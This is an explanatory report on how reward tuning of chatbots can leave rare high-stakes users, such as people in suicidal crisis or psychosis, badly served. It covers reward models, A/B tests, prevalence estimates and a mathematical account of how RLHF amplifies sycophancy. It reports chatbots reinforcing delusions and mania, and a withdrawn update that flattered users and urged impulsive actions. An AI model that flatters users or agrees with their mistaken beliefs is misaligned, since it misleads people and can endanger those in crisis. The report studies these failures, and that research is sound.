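# Reward tuning for average conversations and rare high-stakes user states in deployed chatbots

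## How chatbots are tuned on reward, and how rare the severe conversations are

A chatbot such as OpenAI's ChatGPT or Anthropic's Claude is a large language model that its developer has trained to hold conversations. Much of that training works by reward. The model writes answers, the developer scores them, and the training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. Most of the scored conversations are ordinary requests, such as for a recipe, a cover letter or an explanation of a tax form. But a small share of users write to the same model while they are planning suicide, losing touch with reality, or depending on the chatbot at the expense of their relationships with other people. A slightly too agreeable answer that would do little harm to someone writing a cover letter can be dangerous for someone in crisis. Whether reward from ordinary conversations produces bad answers for users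 in crisis depends partly on how the training works and partly on how rare their conversations are.

### From pre-training to release

In pre-training, a model learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of writing. It can then continue almost any text, but it doesn't consistently answer questions helpfully or decline to answer them. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published after the company withdrew a ChatGPT update that was too eager to please, describes two further stages. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate a broad set of ideal responses written by humans or existing models. In reinforcement learning, which follows, the model answers prompts, and OpenAI rates each answer and updates the model to make higher-rated answers more likely and lower-rated ones less likely.

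A reward signal is any score used in training to push a chatbot towards higher-scoring answers. In reinforcement learning, the chatbot is called a policy, meaning a rule that assigns a probability to each possible answer to a prompt. Training changes these probabilities, and the resulting behaviour carries over to prompts that did not appear in training. How much the probabilities change depends on the optimisation pressure, which is how strongly training or selection pushes the policy towards high-reward answers.

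People cannot rate answers by the million, so developers commonly collect a smaller set of comparisons. A rater sees two answers to one prompt and picks the better. The developer then trains a second model, the reward model, to predict such choices. In the standard version the reward model gives each answer a number *r*, and the predicted chance that people prefer answer A to answer B is

1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

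When two answers have equal scores, the predicted preference for each is 50%. A one-point lead raises the predicted preference for the higher-scoring answer to 73%, and a two-point lead raises it to 88%. Once trained, the reward model can score any answer, including answers to prompts that no rater saw. The score is a prediction of preference, and the formula doesn't include what happens to a reader afterwards.

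Other signals come from rules (does the sum come out right?), from language models that grade answers against a written safety policy, and from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons that users press. OpenAI lists the questions that its own signals are meant to cover: whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether they fit the Model Spec, its published statement of how its models should behave, and whether users like them. In the simplest arrangement the developer adds the signals up with weights,

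R = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₙrₙ,

so that a new signal, even a useful one, makes each of the older signals count for relatively less. Anthropic gives a similar description of its own reinforcement learning, in which rewards rest on a combination of human preference data and data that the company generates from its own thinking about Claude's ideal character. Neither account gives the weights.

Before releasing a model, OpenAI runs it through offline evaluations, which are fixed sets of test prompts on mathematics, coding, chat and general usefulness. Staff also spend time talking to it. Safety evaluations check that it meets a minimum bar; in the spring of 2025 these dealt mostly with malicious users, though they also included questions about suicide and health. Finally, OpenAI runs a small A/B test, in which it gives some users the new version and compares their behaviour and ratings with those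 of users on the old one. It judges the result by aggregate data on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between answers shown side by side, and patterns of use. Training already selects for user approval, and the A/B test does so again, because a version that users like is more likely to be released to everyone.

Tuning for approval can reward sycophancy, which means endorsing or flattering what the user believes, feels or wants when it conflicts with the facts or sound judgement. Anthropic describes it as telling someone what they want to hear. Compliments are the mildest form. OpenAI said its withdrawn update also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. Kindness is not sycophancy, and neither is agreeing with a user who is right. This makes sycophancy hard to measure, because a judge needs to know which response the facts or sound judgement would support.

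A segment is a group of users or conversations that share a feature, such as the Portuguese language, and that a developer scores separately. A high-stakes user state is a condition of the user, such as suicidal intent, psychosis, mania or heavy dependence on the chatbot, in which a bad answer can do severe harm. Segmenting users by state is harder than segmenting them by language. A person may ask for a recipe on Monday and be in crisis on Thursday, and the developer has to infer the change from text that may only hint at it.

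### Three meanings of "the tail"

Statisticians call the thin ends of a distribution its tails, and people who discuss chatbot safety use "the tail" in at least three senses. It can mean a rare input, meaning a user state or conversation that seldom occurs. It can mean a rare output, meaning a bad answer that the model seldom gives to a particular prompt. It can also mean a very severe outcome, such as a death, however common or rare the steps that led to it.

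Severe conversations can be rare even when bad responses within them are common. Transluce, a research organisation that tests AI models, ran more than 50,000 conversations in 2026 between chatbot models and 157 simulated users, which were language models instructed to play people in a mental health crisis. Among the older models, GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 reinforced delusions or mania in 69% to 82% of the relevant conversations. Many of the simulated users were deliberately difficult cases, so these are not rates for real traffic. Still, although few users are psychotic, those who talk to such a model may usually get a bad answer. Messages that carry a clear risk of suicide or self-harm are also rare, but in Anthropic's single-message tests, Claude Opus 4.5 responded to them appropriately 98.6% of the time, which leaves about 14 failures in 1,000.

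An average over all traffic doesn't distinguish a rare user state that the model often answers badly from a common one that it rarely answers badly. Suppose a user state turns up in one message in 10,000 and the model answers it badly 70% of the time. That makes seven bad answers per 100,000 messages. A state that turns up in one message in ten, with a bad answer seven times in 10,000, produces the same total. The two faults take different work to find. For the rare state, a tester has to think of such a user and write or simulate one, after which a handful of conversations will expose the problem. For the common state, the tester already has the prompt but has to run it thousands of times.

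The expected harm from a user state is its frequency, times the chance of a bad answer given that state, times the severity of the harm that a bad answer does. Counting can't measure severity, so someone has to assign it a value. Scoring every failure as one point gives a fawning remark about a poem the same value as encouragement to stop taking medication.

### How many people are in a severe state

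The most widely used estimates of how rare severe conversations are come from *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations*, which OpenAI published in October 2025 alongside reported improvements to its default model. Converting these rates to numbers of people assumes about 800 million weekly users, roughly ChatGPT's audience at the time.

| What OpenAI looked for | Share of weekly users | People, at 800 million | Share of messages |
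|---|---|---|---|
| Possible signs of psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 0.01% |
| Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.05% (this share also includes implicit signs and suicidal ideation) |
| Potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.03% |

The share of messages is lower than the share of users because one such message in a week is enough to count the person, whose other messages may be about anything. For psychosis or mania, the share of users is seven times the share of messages. That would mean a user with such signs sends about a seventh as many flagged messages as an average user sends in total, but the ratio is imprecise because the figures are rounded to a hundredth of a percent.

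The share of people affected is what matters for harm, but reward tuning depends more on the share of messages, since reward signals score individual answers and most answers are about something else. If a developer drew a million training prompts in proportion to this traffic, about 100 would show signs of psychosis or mania. An A/B test counts users, but the numbers are still small. Of 100,000 people who tried a new version for a week, about 70 would show those signs, and about 150 would show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent.

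OpenAI calls the estimates its current best and warns that they may change materially as its definitions, measurement methods and users' behaviour change. The categories overlap, so adding them up overstates the total. The share of users in at least one category is between 0.15% and 0.37%, or 1.2 to 3 million people. The most serious warning is that OpenAI has to accept false alarms to catch a useful fraction of the real cases, a problem it compares to screening for a rare disease. For example, a detector might catch 99% of messages with signs of psychosis or mania and wrongly flag 1% of all others. In a million messages with 100 real cases, it would flag 99 of the real cases and nearly 10,000 messages with no signs of either condition. OpenAI's post gives no error rates for its own detector, so outsiders cannot correct the estimates. False alarms make the estimates too high, but they also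 miss some users who only hint at their condition or never mention it.

No similar, newer estimate seems to have replaced these. In February 2026 OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) put weekly users at more than 900 million without revising the shares. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) applied the old 0.15% to the new total to get over 1.35 million people a week with suicidal plans or intent. *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (2026), a study of people with suicidal ideation and other mental health concerns who turn to chatbots, cites the same percentage. In September 2026 OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) put the audience at more than one billion, for which the same calculation would give 1.5 million. All of these estimates rely on one company's analysis in one month. They rose because ChatGPT's audience grew, and they don't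 show whether the share of users in crisis has changed.

Independent work measures something broader. McBain, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Prevalence of Mental Health Discussions in Publicly Available Generative AI Conversations*, ran a language-model classifier over 620,699 ChatGPT conversations from a public collection. Under a narrow definition, which required a real, identifiable person explicitly seeking help with a psychological problem, 0.21% of conversations qualified. Under a wide one, which required only that mental health be present as a topic, 4.90% did. This 23-fold gap is the paper's firmest result, and the percentages themselves are less certain. In a check against human reviewers, the classifier had a specificity of 95%, meaning it wrongly flagged 5% of the conversations that were not about mental health. An error of that size could alone account for a figure like 4.90%.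 The collection also includes only conversations that users chose to make public, as epocrates' *Defining mental health use of AI* (2026) notes, and people in crisis may be less willing to share theirs. Neither definition isolates crises, so neither percentage can confirm or refute OpenAI's. McBain and colleagues want future counts to separate crisis or high-risk conversations from clinical ones and from everyday emotional talk.

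Everyday emotional talk is a small part of chatbot use. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) found that practical guidance, information seeking and writing make up nearly 80% of conversations, while relationships and personal reflection account for 1.9% of messages. Timewell's *Can AI Support Emotional Wellbeing?*, a second-hand summary of Anthropic's research, reports that emotional support makes up about 2.9% of Claude use.

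Such use looks much more common when measured by the share of people who report it. *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents*, a 2026 survey of Americans aged 12 to 21, found that 19.2% of respondents had at some time asked a chatbot for mental health advice. Of those, 63.3% had told nobody about it, and 91.7% called the advice somewhat or very helpful, though this doesn't show whether the advice was sound.

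Developers can include a higher share of severe cases in their tests than occurs in traffic, but general collections of test questions can contain nearly as few as traffic does. *The Validity Gap in Health AI Evaluation* (2026) counted 73 queries about suicidal ideation and 36 about self-harm across a set of health benchmarks, together under 0.7% of the total. Only nine of the 73 came from benchmarks built on conversation, while 62 were forum posts. OpenAI says that most evaluations of AI in mental health have concentrated on emergencies. That is consistent with these counts, because a specialised test may consist largely of crises even when the general test used for a headline score contains almost none.

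Even a separate score for mental health may hide failures in the rarest and most severe conversations. *Making Medical AI Benchmarks Clinically Interpretable* (2026) identified the 332 mental health conversations in HealthBench, OpenAI's set of 5,000 health conversations. Postpartum depression made up 26.8% of them, suicidal crisis 4.5% (about 15 conversations) and psychosis 0.9% (about three). A model could fail all three psychosis conversations and its mental health score would barely change. These numbers show that an average can miss such users, but they don't show that models treat them worse, because good habits from ordinary conversations might carry over to a crisis just as bad ones might. The open questions are whether tuning and testing on the average leaves users in high-stakes states worse served, and whether separate attention to them, in testing or in training, reduces bad answers.

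## Why a good average can hide a badly served group

A developer can sum up a chatbot's performance as its average reward over many conversations. If each conversation belongs to exactly one segment, that average is

average reward = p₁m₁ + p₂m₂ + … + pₖmₖ,

where p is a segment's share of conversations and m is the mean reward within it. A segment with a small p has little effect on the total, whatever happens to the people in it.

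### The arithmetic of a small segment

Suppose rewards run from 0 to 1 and people in a suicidal crisis account for 0.15% of conversations. If a new version of the model fails all of these people, and their mean reward drops from 1 to 0, the overall average falls by 0.0015. If the same version earns 0.01 more in every other conversation, that raises the average by 0.9985 × 0.01, or just under 0.01. The gain is more than six times the loss, so a developer who chose between versions by average reward alone would release the new one.

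The 0.15% is OpenAI's figure for weekly users. With its figure for messages, 0.05%, total failure would lower the average by at most 0.0005.

The result also depends on the scale, because a reward that cannot go below 0 limits how much any harm can count. If the developer scored a dangerous answer to someone in crisis at −100, total failure with this group would lower the average by about 0.15, and the new version would score below the old one. But training a reward model on people's choices between two answers offers no obvious way to include such a score.

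An average can rise even when no answer has improved. Suppose a model scores 0.9 on routine writing tasks and 0.5 on difficult ones. If routine tasks go from 80% to 90% of requests, its average rises from 0.82 to 0.86. *When Both Sides Adapt* (2026), a paper on testing models with live users, warns of this effect and recommends a separate estimate for each important class of prompt.

### Why rarity alone is not enough

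This arithmetic explains why a developer might accept a bad version, but not why training would produce one. Suppose the policy can identify the segment from the conversation and answer each segment differently. Its answers to people in crisis then don't affect its answers to anyone else, and the average is highest when every segment's mean reward m is as high as possible. Raising m for the crisis segment from 0 to 1 adds only 0.0015 to the average, but it doesn't lower the reward from any other segment, so a policy that fails those users doesn't maximize the average.

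So a small segment fares badly only if there is some cause besides its size. In chatbots, the likely causes are traits that carry over from one segment to another, too few training examples, a user state that isn't apparent from the text, and a reward that is wrong within the segment.

Warmth tuned for ordinary conversations can carry over to conversations with people in crisis. Suppose a policy has a single warmth setting for everyone, and 0.15% of users are in crisis. Ordinary users are best served at 0.8 and people in crisis at 0.3, and the reward falls with the square of the distance from the best setting. The setting with the highest average reward is 0.9985 × 0.8 + 0.0015 × 0.3, or about 0.799, so people in crisis get almost exactly the warmth that suits everyone else. Real chatbots adjust to context much better than this, but they still have defaults. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*,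 a post about its withdrawn update, acknowledges that a single default cannot suit the preferences of 500 million weekly users.

Training a model to sound warmer can also make it less accurate. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, took real conversations and rewrote the model's answers in a warmer style, aiming to keep the content the same. They trained five models on these answers and then asked them factual and medical questions. On plain questions, the warm models gave wrong answers 7.4 percentage points more often than the originals. When the user also expressed sadness, the gap grew to 11.9 points. Training on cold rewrites of the same conversations did no comparable damage, which suggests that the warmth caused the errors, not the retraining itself. Scores on standard tests of general knowledge and mathematics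 hardly changed, except for a drop in general knowledge in the smallest model, so a developer who watched only those tests would have noticed little.

The experiment shows that a change of style learned on general conversations can alter the substance of answers, and can do so more for some users than for others. Not every personal disclosure made things worse, since the gap narrowed to 5.2 points when users expressed deference to the model. The training used imitation rather than reward, and the questions came from quizzes and medical exams rather than from people in crisis.

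Even if a policy could in principle treat each segment separately, a segment's share of traffic would still matter because training runs use a limited amount of data. If a developer collected 50,000 human comparisons in proportion to traffic, about 25 would involve signs of suicidal thinking. The reward model would have to score most answers to these users by extrapolating from other conversations, and the policy would then learn from those scores.

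Sometimes a chatbot can't tell a user's state from the text. A message such as "I've hardly slept all week and I've never had so many ideas" might come from an excited student or from someone entering a manic episode. The policy draws its answer from the same distribution whoever wrote the message. Suppose 5% of the people who send it are manic. An enthusiastic answer earns a reward of 0 with them and 0.9 with everyone else, for an average of 0.855, while a more careful answer earns 0.8 with everyone. The enthusiastic answer has the higher average until the manic share passes about 11%. A model could avoid this dilemma by asking about sleep and mood before it responds to the ideas, if its training doesn't penalise questions.

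The remaining possibility is that the reward favors the wrong answers within the segment. If the reward is user approval, and a person with a delusion approves of answers that endorse it, then harmful answers will score highly and the segment's mean reward will look excellent. Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* describes an experiment in which participants preferred sycophantic models even when these gave them bad advice. The experiment dealt with personal relationships, not psychosis, but it shows that user approval is not a reliable sign of good advice.

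The right fix depends on the cause. Adding crisis conversations to the training data would help if there were too few examples. It would help much less if users' messages didn't reveal their state, and if the reward were wrong, it would reinforce the harmful answer.

### What a reward model learns from people who differ

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, worked out what happens when a reward model pools people's choices without information about their circumstances. They call this missing information hidden context, which covers anything that affects a person's choice between answers but isn't an input to the reward model. Examples include a rater's income and a user's undisclosed mania.

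Their example is a college admissions chatbot whose customers are mostly well off. Most of them would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students, so training on their feedback makes the chatbot mention it less. Suppose 80% of customers have high incomes, and the information causes each of them 1 unit of annoyance but gives each low-income customer 10 units of benefit. Including it then produces an average net benefit of 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2 units per customer. But only 20% of customers choose the answer that includes it. A reward model fitted to these choices scores that answer about 1.4 points lower than the alternative, and reinforcement learning then makes the chatbot less likely to give it.

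The reward model goes wrong here because it counts each choice as one vote, however much is at stake for the person choosing. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that when there are more than two possible answers, the standard method ranks them by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each answer by how often people would choose it over each alternative, averaged across the alternatives. They also prove that no method that uses only such choices can always recover the ranking by average benefit, even with unlimited data, so collecting more clicks of the same kind cannot be a general solution.

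Not every pooled reward model has this problem. If hidden differences between people add the same sort of random noise to the value of every answer, the model normally ranks answers by their average benefit. The method fails when hidden context, such as a concealed crisis, changes the value of some answers much more than others. Siththaranjan and colleagues add that giving more weight to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous too. These might include chatbot users who badly want a false belief confirmed.

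One proposed remedy is a reward model that gives each answer a range of possible scores instead of a single score. A wide range indicates that people disagreed about the answer or that the criteria they applied conflicted. A risk-averse developer can then rank answers by the low end of the range, which penalises answers that some raters loved and others condemned.

They tested the idea on a public dataset in which half of the comparisons reward helpfulness and half reward harmlessness, without telling the reward model which was which. They then gave it pairs of answers, one safe and one harmful, to prompts designed to trick a chatbot into misbehaving. A standard reward model preferred the harmful answer in 25.1% of pairs, and the best risk-averse version, which used the 1st percentile of each range, preferred it in 13.4%. Scoring by the middle of the range raised the figure to 32.1%, so the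 improvement came from scoring cautiously and not from using a range. On harmless prompts, the risk-averse version picked the answer that people had found more helpful 66.2% of the time, against 68.2% for the standard model.

These results are for reward models, and no chatbot was involved. Estimating a low percentile can also miss very small groups. In the test, each of the two competing criteria supplied half of the data. If 0.15% of raters found an answer disastrous and everyone else liked it, an accurate estimate of its 1st percentile would still be favourable, because the disastrous scores would all lie below that point. To protect so small a group, the developer would have to estimate a much lower percentile, where there is hardly any data.

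Researchers have not settled what a reward model's target should be when people disagree. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, leaves open whether it should be an average, a separate score for each subgroup, a personal score or an aggregate that is robust across groups. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) argues for personal scores, partly because existing models mispredict the choices of minority raters even when they predict the majority's well. Personal scores would help the low-income student, but for someone whose illness shapes what they want to hear, a more accurate model of their preferences could make the answers worse.

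### When badly served users leave

Each group's share of the weighted average can change if a developer keeps retraining on data from its own users. *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues, 2018) models a service that people abandon when it works badly for them. In each round, groups with higher error rates lose more of their members, a fixed number of newcomers join each group, and the developer retrains on the current users. A badly served group therefore shrinks, counts for less in the next round of training, and then gets even worse service.

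A gap can develop even between groups that start out equal. In one simulation, two groups of 1,000 users began with similarly high accuracy. Chance errors made one group slightly smaller, retraining then favoured the larger group, and after 500 rounds almost no data came from the smaller one. This result also depended on a conflict between the groups, because the best rule for either one was no better than a coin toss for the other. This is the carry-over problem with a feedback loop added. Where a model can serve both groups well at once, losing some members of one does much less damage.

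Hashimoto and colleagues also had 1,000 online workers copy out tweets in one of two American dialects, using autocomplete systems trained on different mixtures of the two. They asked each worker whether they would keep using the system, and used the answers in their model of who stays and who leaves. The retention rates are therefore based on what people said they would do, and the researchers simulated the spiral rather than observing it in a live service.

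How far this applies to chatbots depends on whether badly served users quit. Some surely do, and others may keep using the chatbot but stop raising a subject it handles poorly. *When Both Sides Adapt* points out that an experiment may then fail to detect a real improvement, because hardly anyone sends the prompts on which the new model is better. People who depend heavily on a chatbot may instead send more messages as their condition worsens, which would give them more weight in later training. That would protect them if the reward reflected their interests, but if it reflected their approval, training would reinforce whatever kept them coming back.

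### A measured parallel in medical imaging

In medical imaging, researchers can directly measure how a model's performance on a subgroup differs from its average, because a specialist can go back to the images and label the subgroups. Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) did this for several X-ray models in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*. They use "hidden stratification" to mean unrecognised subgroups within a category on which a model may perform differently. They measured performance by the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that the model scores a randomly chosen positive case higher than a randomly chosen negative one. A perfect model has an AUC of 1, and random guessing gives 0.5.

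| Subgroup | Share of its category | AUC in the subgroup | AUC for the whole category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collapsed lung, chest drain visible | 80% | 0.94 | 0.87 |
| Collapsed lung, no chest drain | 20% | 0.77 | 0.87 |
| Abnormal limb X-ray, metal hardware | 11% | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| Abnormal limb X-ray, degenerative joint disease | 43% | 0.76 | 0.91 |

The collapsed-lung result is alarming because the model did best on patients whom doctors had already treated with a chest drain, the usual treatment, and worst on those still in danger. The overall score of 0.87 did not show this difference. A chatbot would have a similar fault if it responded well to users who say outright that they are in crisis but poorly to those whose crisis nobody has noticed yet.

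The limb X-rays support the argument that rarity alone doesn't determine how well a model does on a subgroup. The subgroup with metal hardware was the smaller of the two, but hardware is easy to see, and the model did very well on it. Degenerative joint disease was common, but its signs are subtle, and the original labels included only 60% of cases. In a separate set of hip X-rays, a model found 98.1% of all fractures but only 90.0% of subtle ones, which made up 6% of the total. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues list low prevalence as one of four causes of poor subgroup performance, along with poor labels, subtle features and misleading cues such as the drain.

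They also tried to find the weak subgroups automatically, by clustering images that the model represented in similar ways. This worked fairly well for collapsed lungs, where drains appeared in 84% of the low-error cluster and 17% of the high-error one, but it separated almost nothing for the limb X-rays. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) still treats missing subgroup labels as an unsolved problem in medical imaging. Chatbot developers probably face a harder version, since a radiologist can usually confirm a collapsed lung from the image, but a transcript may not be enough to tell whether the user was psychotic.

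### Why an A/B test misses the harm

An A/B test can easily miss a tripling of the failure rate in a small group, even though it puts the new version in front of real users, including some in crisis. A test with 10,000 users includes only about 15 people from a segment of 0.15%. Suppose the old version gives a harmful answer to 5% of such people and the new version to 15%. The expected number of cases rises from 0.75 to 2.25, a difference that chance can hide. The old version would produce two or more cases about 17% of the time, and the new one would produce one or none about 32% of the time.

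Even this assumes that someone is counting the right cases. The change adds 1.5 failures across all 10,000 users, too few to notice among ordinary complaints in an overall rating. If the affected users liked the harmful answers, their ratings would raise the new version's score. OpenAI acknowledged after its 2025 update that its A/B tests had lacked the signals to show sycophancy in enough detail.

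A bigger test would help. By a standard calculation, a test needs about 140 people from the segment in each arm, and therefore about 93,000 users per arm, to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 5% to 15% at the usual 5% significance level. A company with hundreds of millions of users could run a test that large, but it would still have to separate the 140 from the people its detector flagged by mistake.

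Detecting smaller changes takes far more people. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) calculates that detecting a drop in a failure rate from 1% to 0.5% takes about 4,700 prompts per arm at the same standard. If the affected group were 0.15% of users and each member supplied one prompt, an A/B test would need over three million users per arm to collect that many. A developer can get the same number much more cheaply by writing or simulating prompts, but they may not resemble what real users would send.

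Online platforms that monitor forbidden content build special systems to measure uncommon events in live traffic. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) reports that 10,000 to 100,000 labels a day were typically enough to detect relative changes of 5% to 6.5%. *Calibrate Globally, Measure Everywhere* (2026) describes an experiment in which a single round of labelling by a language model could not detect a 4% relative fall in one category of content. Analysts detected the fall by combining daily results from a cheaper model, which was calibrated on labelled examples and run on much more of the traffic. That category made up about 3.8% of what users saw, some 25 times the share of the crisis segment in the example. The method might work for chatbots, but only if a developer decides in advance which harm to look for and can recognise it in a transcript.

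Ratings can also miss harm, however many users give them, because people rate an answer within moments of reading it and the harm may appear weeks later. Someone who stops taking medication with a chatbot's encouragement may feel well for some time before relapsing, and growing dependence on the chatbot looks like healthy engagement in a week's usage figures. To detect such harm, a developer would have to follow the same people for much longer and learn something about their lives outside the chat.

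## How preference training turns into agreement with the user

Tuning a chatbot on human preferences can make it more likely to agree with a user's mistaken belief instead of correcting it. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, found widespread sycophancy in five chatbots. They also found that people were more likely to prefer an answer that matched the user's beliefs, even after allowing for how truthful it was. This pointed to a cause, but it didn't explain how people's preferences change what a chatbot writes, or why they sometimes don't. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) worked out the mathematics in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback).

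### From reward to behaviour

The starting point is a base model, meaning the policy as it was before reward training. A policy that chased reward alone could drift into strange answers that happen to score well, so developers usually penalise it for moving away from the base model. Training then looks for the policy with the highest value of

average reward − (1/β) × distance from the base model.

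The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one set of probabilities differs from another. β is the optimisation pressure. When β is large, the penalty for distance is small and the reward outweighs it.

This problem has an exact solution. For each prompt, the best policy gives every answer

new probability = base probability × e^(β × reward) ÷ Z,

where Z is the average of e^(β × reward) over the base model's answers, and makes the new probabilities add up to 1. Training in this idealised form only reweights answers that the base model could already give. At β = 1, if one answer scores a point more than another, its probability relative to the other grows by a factor of 2.7.

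Now let A be 1 for an answer that endorses the user's mistaken belief and 0 for one that corrects it. Shapira and colleagues prove that training changes the rate of agreement by

Cov(A, e^(β × reward)) ÷ Z,

where Cov is the covariance across the base model's answers. The covariance is positive when agreeing answers tend to have higher values of e^(β × reward) than correcting ones. Since Z is always positive, agreement rises exactly when the covariance is positive. With only two kinds of answer, the covariance equals

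p(1 − p) × (W₁ − W₀),

where p is the base model's rate of agreement, and W₁ and W₀ are the average values of e^(β × reward) for agreeing and correcting answers.

Suppose every answer that agrees with the user scores 1 and every answer that corrects the user scores 0. Training then multiplies the odds of agreement by e^β. If the base model agrees 20% of the time, its odds of agreeing are 1 to 4. At β = 1, training raises those odds to 2.7 to 4, or about 40% of the time.

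| Base rate of agreement | β = 1 | β = 2 | β = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 40% | 65% | 97% |
| 1% | 2.7% | 7% | 60% |

The second row describes a model that is sure of the facts and corrects the user 99 times in 100. Its p(1 − p) is about 0.01, compared with 0.16 for the other model, so moderate training hardly affects it. A reward that favours agreement therefore does the most damage where the base model is uncertain. But heavy training makes even the second model agree with the user more than half the time.

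When pressure is weak, the change in agreement is roughly β × p(1 − p) × (mean reward of agreeing answers − mean reward of correcting answers), so agreement rises only if agreeing answers have the higher mean. Under stronger pressure, the highest scores matter more than the means, which can reverse the direction of the change. Suppose correcting answers always score 1, while nine in ten agreeing answers score 0 and the tenth scores 3. Agreeing answers average only 0.3, and light training at β = 0.5 lowers agreement from 20% to 17%. Training at β = 2 instead raises it to 58%, because the few high-scoring answers get much more weight. A developer who measured sycophancy only after light training could therefore wrongly expect heavier training to reduce it too.

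### How raters create the gap

Only raters' choices in mixed pairs, where one answer agrees with the user and the other corrects them, bear directly on whether agreement should outscore correction. If a share q of raters prefers the agreeing answer, the log-odds for that pair are ln(q ÷ (1 − q)). Shapira and colleagues average these log-odds over all mixed pairs to measure rater bias. When the reward model can reproduce the raters' choices exactly, this average equals the gap in mean reward between agreeing and correcting answers.

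A steady 73% preference for agreement therefore produces the gap of 1 in the example above, and a 55% preference produces a gap of 0.2. Pressure multiplies the gap, so a 55% preference at β = 5 has the same effect as a 73% preference at β = 1.

Real reward models don't fit people's choices exactly, but the result still holds if the bias is large enough compared with the reward model's average error on mixed pairs. For example, if all the preference rates lie between 10% and 90% and the reward model's estimates of them are off by two percentage points on average, any bias above about 0.22 guarantees a gap in favour of agreement.

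Agreement can win most comparisons and still become rarer at first. Suppose 60% of raters prefer the agreeing answer in most mixed pairs, but one agreeing answer in 20 is so bad that only one rater in 10,000 would choose it. Agreement wins 57% of comparisons overall, but the average log-odds are slightly negative, so very light training makes agreement rarer. More training soon reverses this. By β = 1, training has almost eliminated the terrible answers but has made the mildly popular ones more common, and total agreement has risen from 20% to 26%.

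Raters might lean towards agreement because it feels more supportive, or because they share the user's misconception. The second cause should be strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers, as with thumbs-up buttons. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that ratings from prompt writers produce more sycophantic models than independent ratings do, but have not tested this.

Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, found only a weak preference for validating answers in three public datasets, often concentrated where agreement was appropriate. This weakens the idea that raters simply like flattery. But the researchers point out that a model trained on many cases where the user was right could learn to associate reward with agreement in general. It might then agree with the few users who are dangerously wrong, even if each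 rating was reasonable.

Shapira and colleagues see their analysis as support for replacing human ratings with explicit rules or judge models. But a judge model can introduce the same gap through its written criteria. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had a model write grading criteria for 20 values, such as supportiveness and social harmony, without mentioning sycophancy in the request. The criteria for social harmony rewarded answers that avoided contentious corrections even when the user was wrong about the facts.

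The researchers then trained a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, on each set of criteria, and separately on criteria that favoured the opposite of each value. The versions trained to favour the values agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of test cases, and the opposite versions in 36.9%. The difference grew from 0.3 percentage points after 10 training steps to 3 after 1,000, which fits the idea that optimisation amplifies a bias in the reward. The difference was still modest, and the researchers had picked these values because they seemed likely to produce it. With 20 values chosen at random, the versions trained to favour a value sometimes agreed inappropriately more often than the opposite versions and sometimes less often.

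### What public reward models favour

Shapira and colleagues tested their theory on factual questions, mostly trivia and common misconceptions. They added a user's opinion to each question. In some cases the user suggested an answer but admitted to being unsure, and in others the user challenged the model's first answer and asked whether it was sure. In one example, a user asks whether muscle can turn into fat without exercise and says they think it can.

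Three public reward models scored 128 answers to each prompt, 64 generated under an instruction to support the user and 64 under an instruction to be accurate. On roughly 30% to 40% of prompts, the supportive answers had the higher mean score. The share was similar for all three reward models, although the largest had well over ten times as many parameters as the smallest.

The next step was to test whether these gaps predicted behaviour. In best-of-N selection, a model writes N answers to a prompt and the developer keeps the one with the highest reward. The model itself doesn't change, and a larger N applies more optimisation pressure. If every answer that agrees with the user outscores every answer that corrects them, and 20% of the model's answers agree, selection returns an agreeing answer 59% of the time with N = 4 and 97% with N = 16. If only 1% of the model's answers agree, selection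 with N = 16 returns an agreeing answer about 15% of the time.

The real scores overlapped more than that, but sycophancy still changed as predicted. As N grew, it rose on prompts where the reward favoured agreement and fell on prompts where the reward favoured correction. The answers used to measure the gaps came from a different model than the one under selection, so the result did not depend on one model's writing. Shapira and colleagues also compared a model before and after reinforcement learning and found more sycophancy afterwards, although a single comparison is weak evidence about training in general.

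The scores might partly reflect style. An instruction to support the user probably produces a more encouraging tone as well as agreement, and the researchers did not control for the length or emotional intensity of the answers. The reward models were also smaller than many that companies use. The biggest limit for this report is that the prompts were about facts, and none involved a person in crisis.

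### A penalty for agreement

The theory also yields a remedy. On prompts that contain a mistaken belief, the developer subtracts a penalty from the reward of every agreeing answer:

corrected reward = reward − λA.

The right penalty for a particular prompt is λ = (1/β) × ln(W₁ ÷ W₀), or zero if that is negative. In the example with a constant gap of 1, λ is also 1, and agreement stays at the base model's 20% whatever the value of β. Of all the policies that agree no more often than the base model, the one trained with this penalty is closest to what training without it would have produced. The penalty prevents training from adding sycophancy, but it doesn't remove any that the base model already had.

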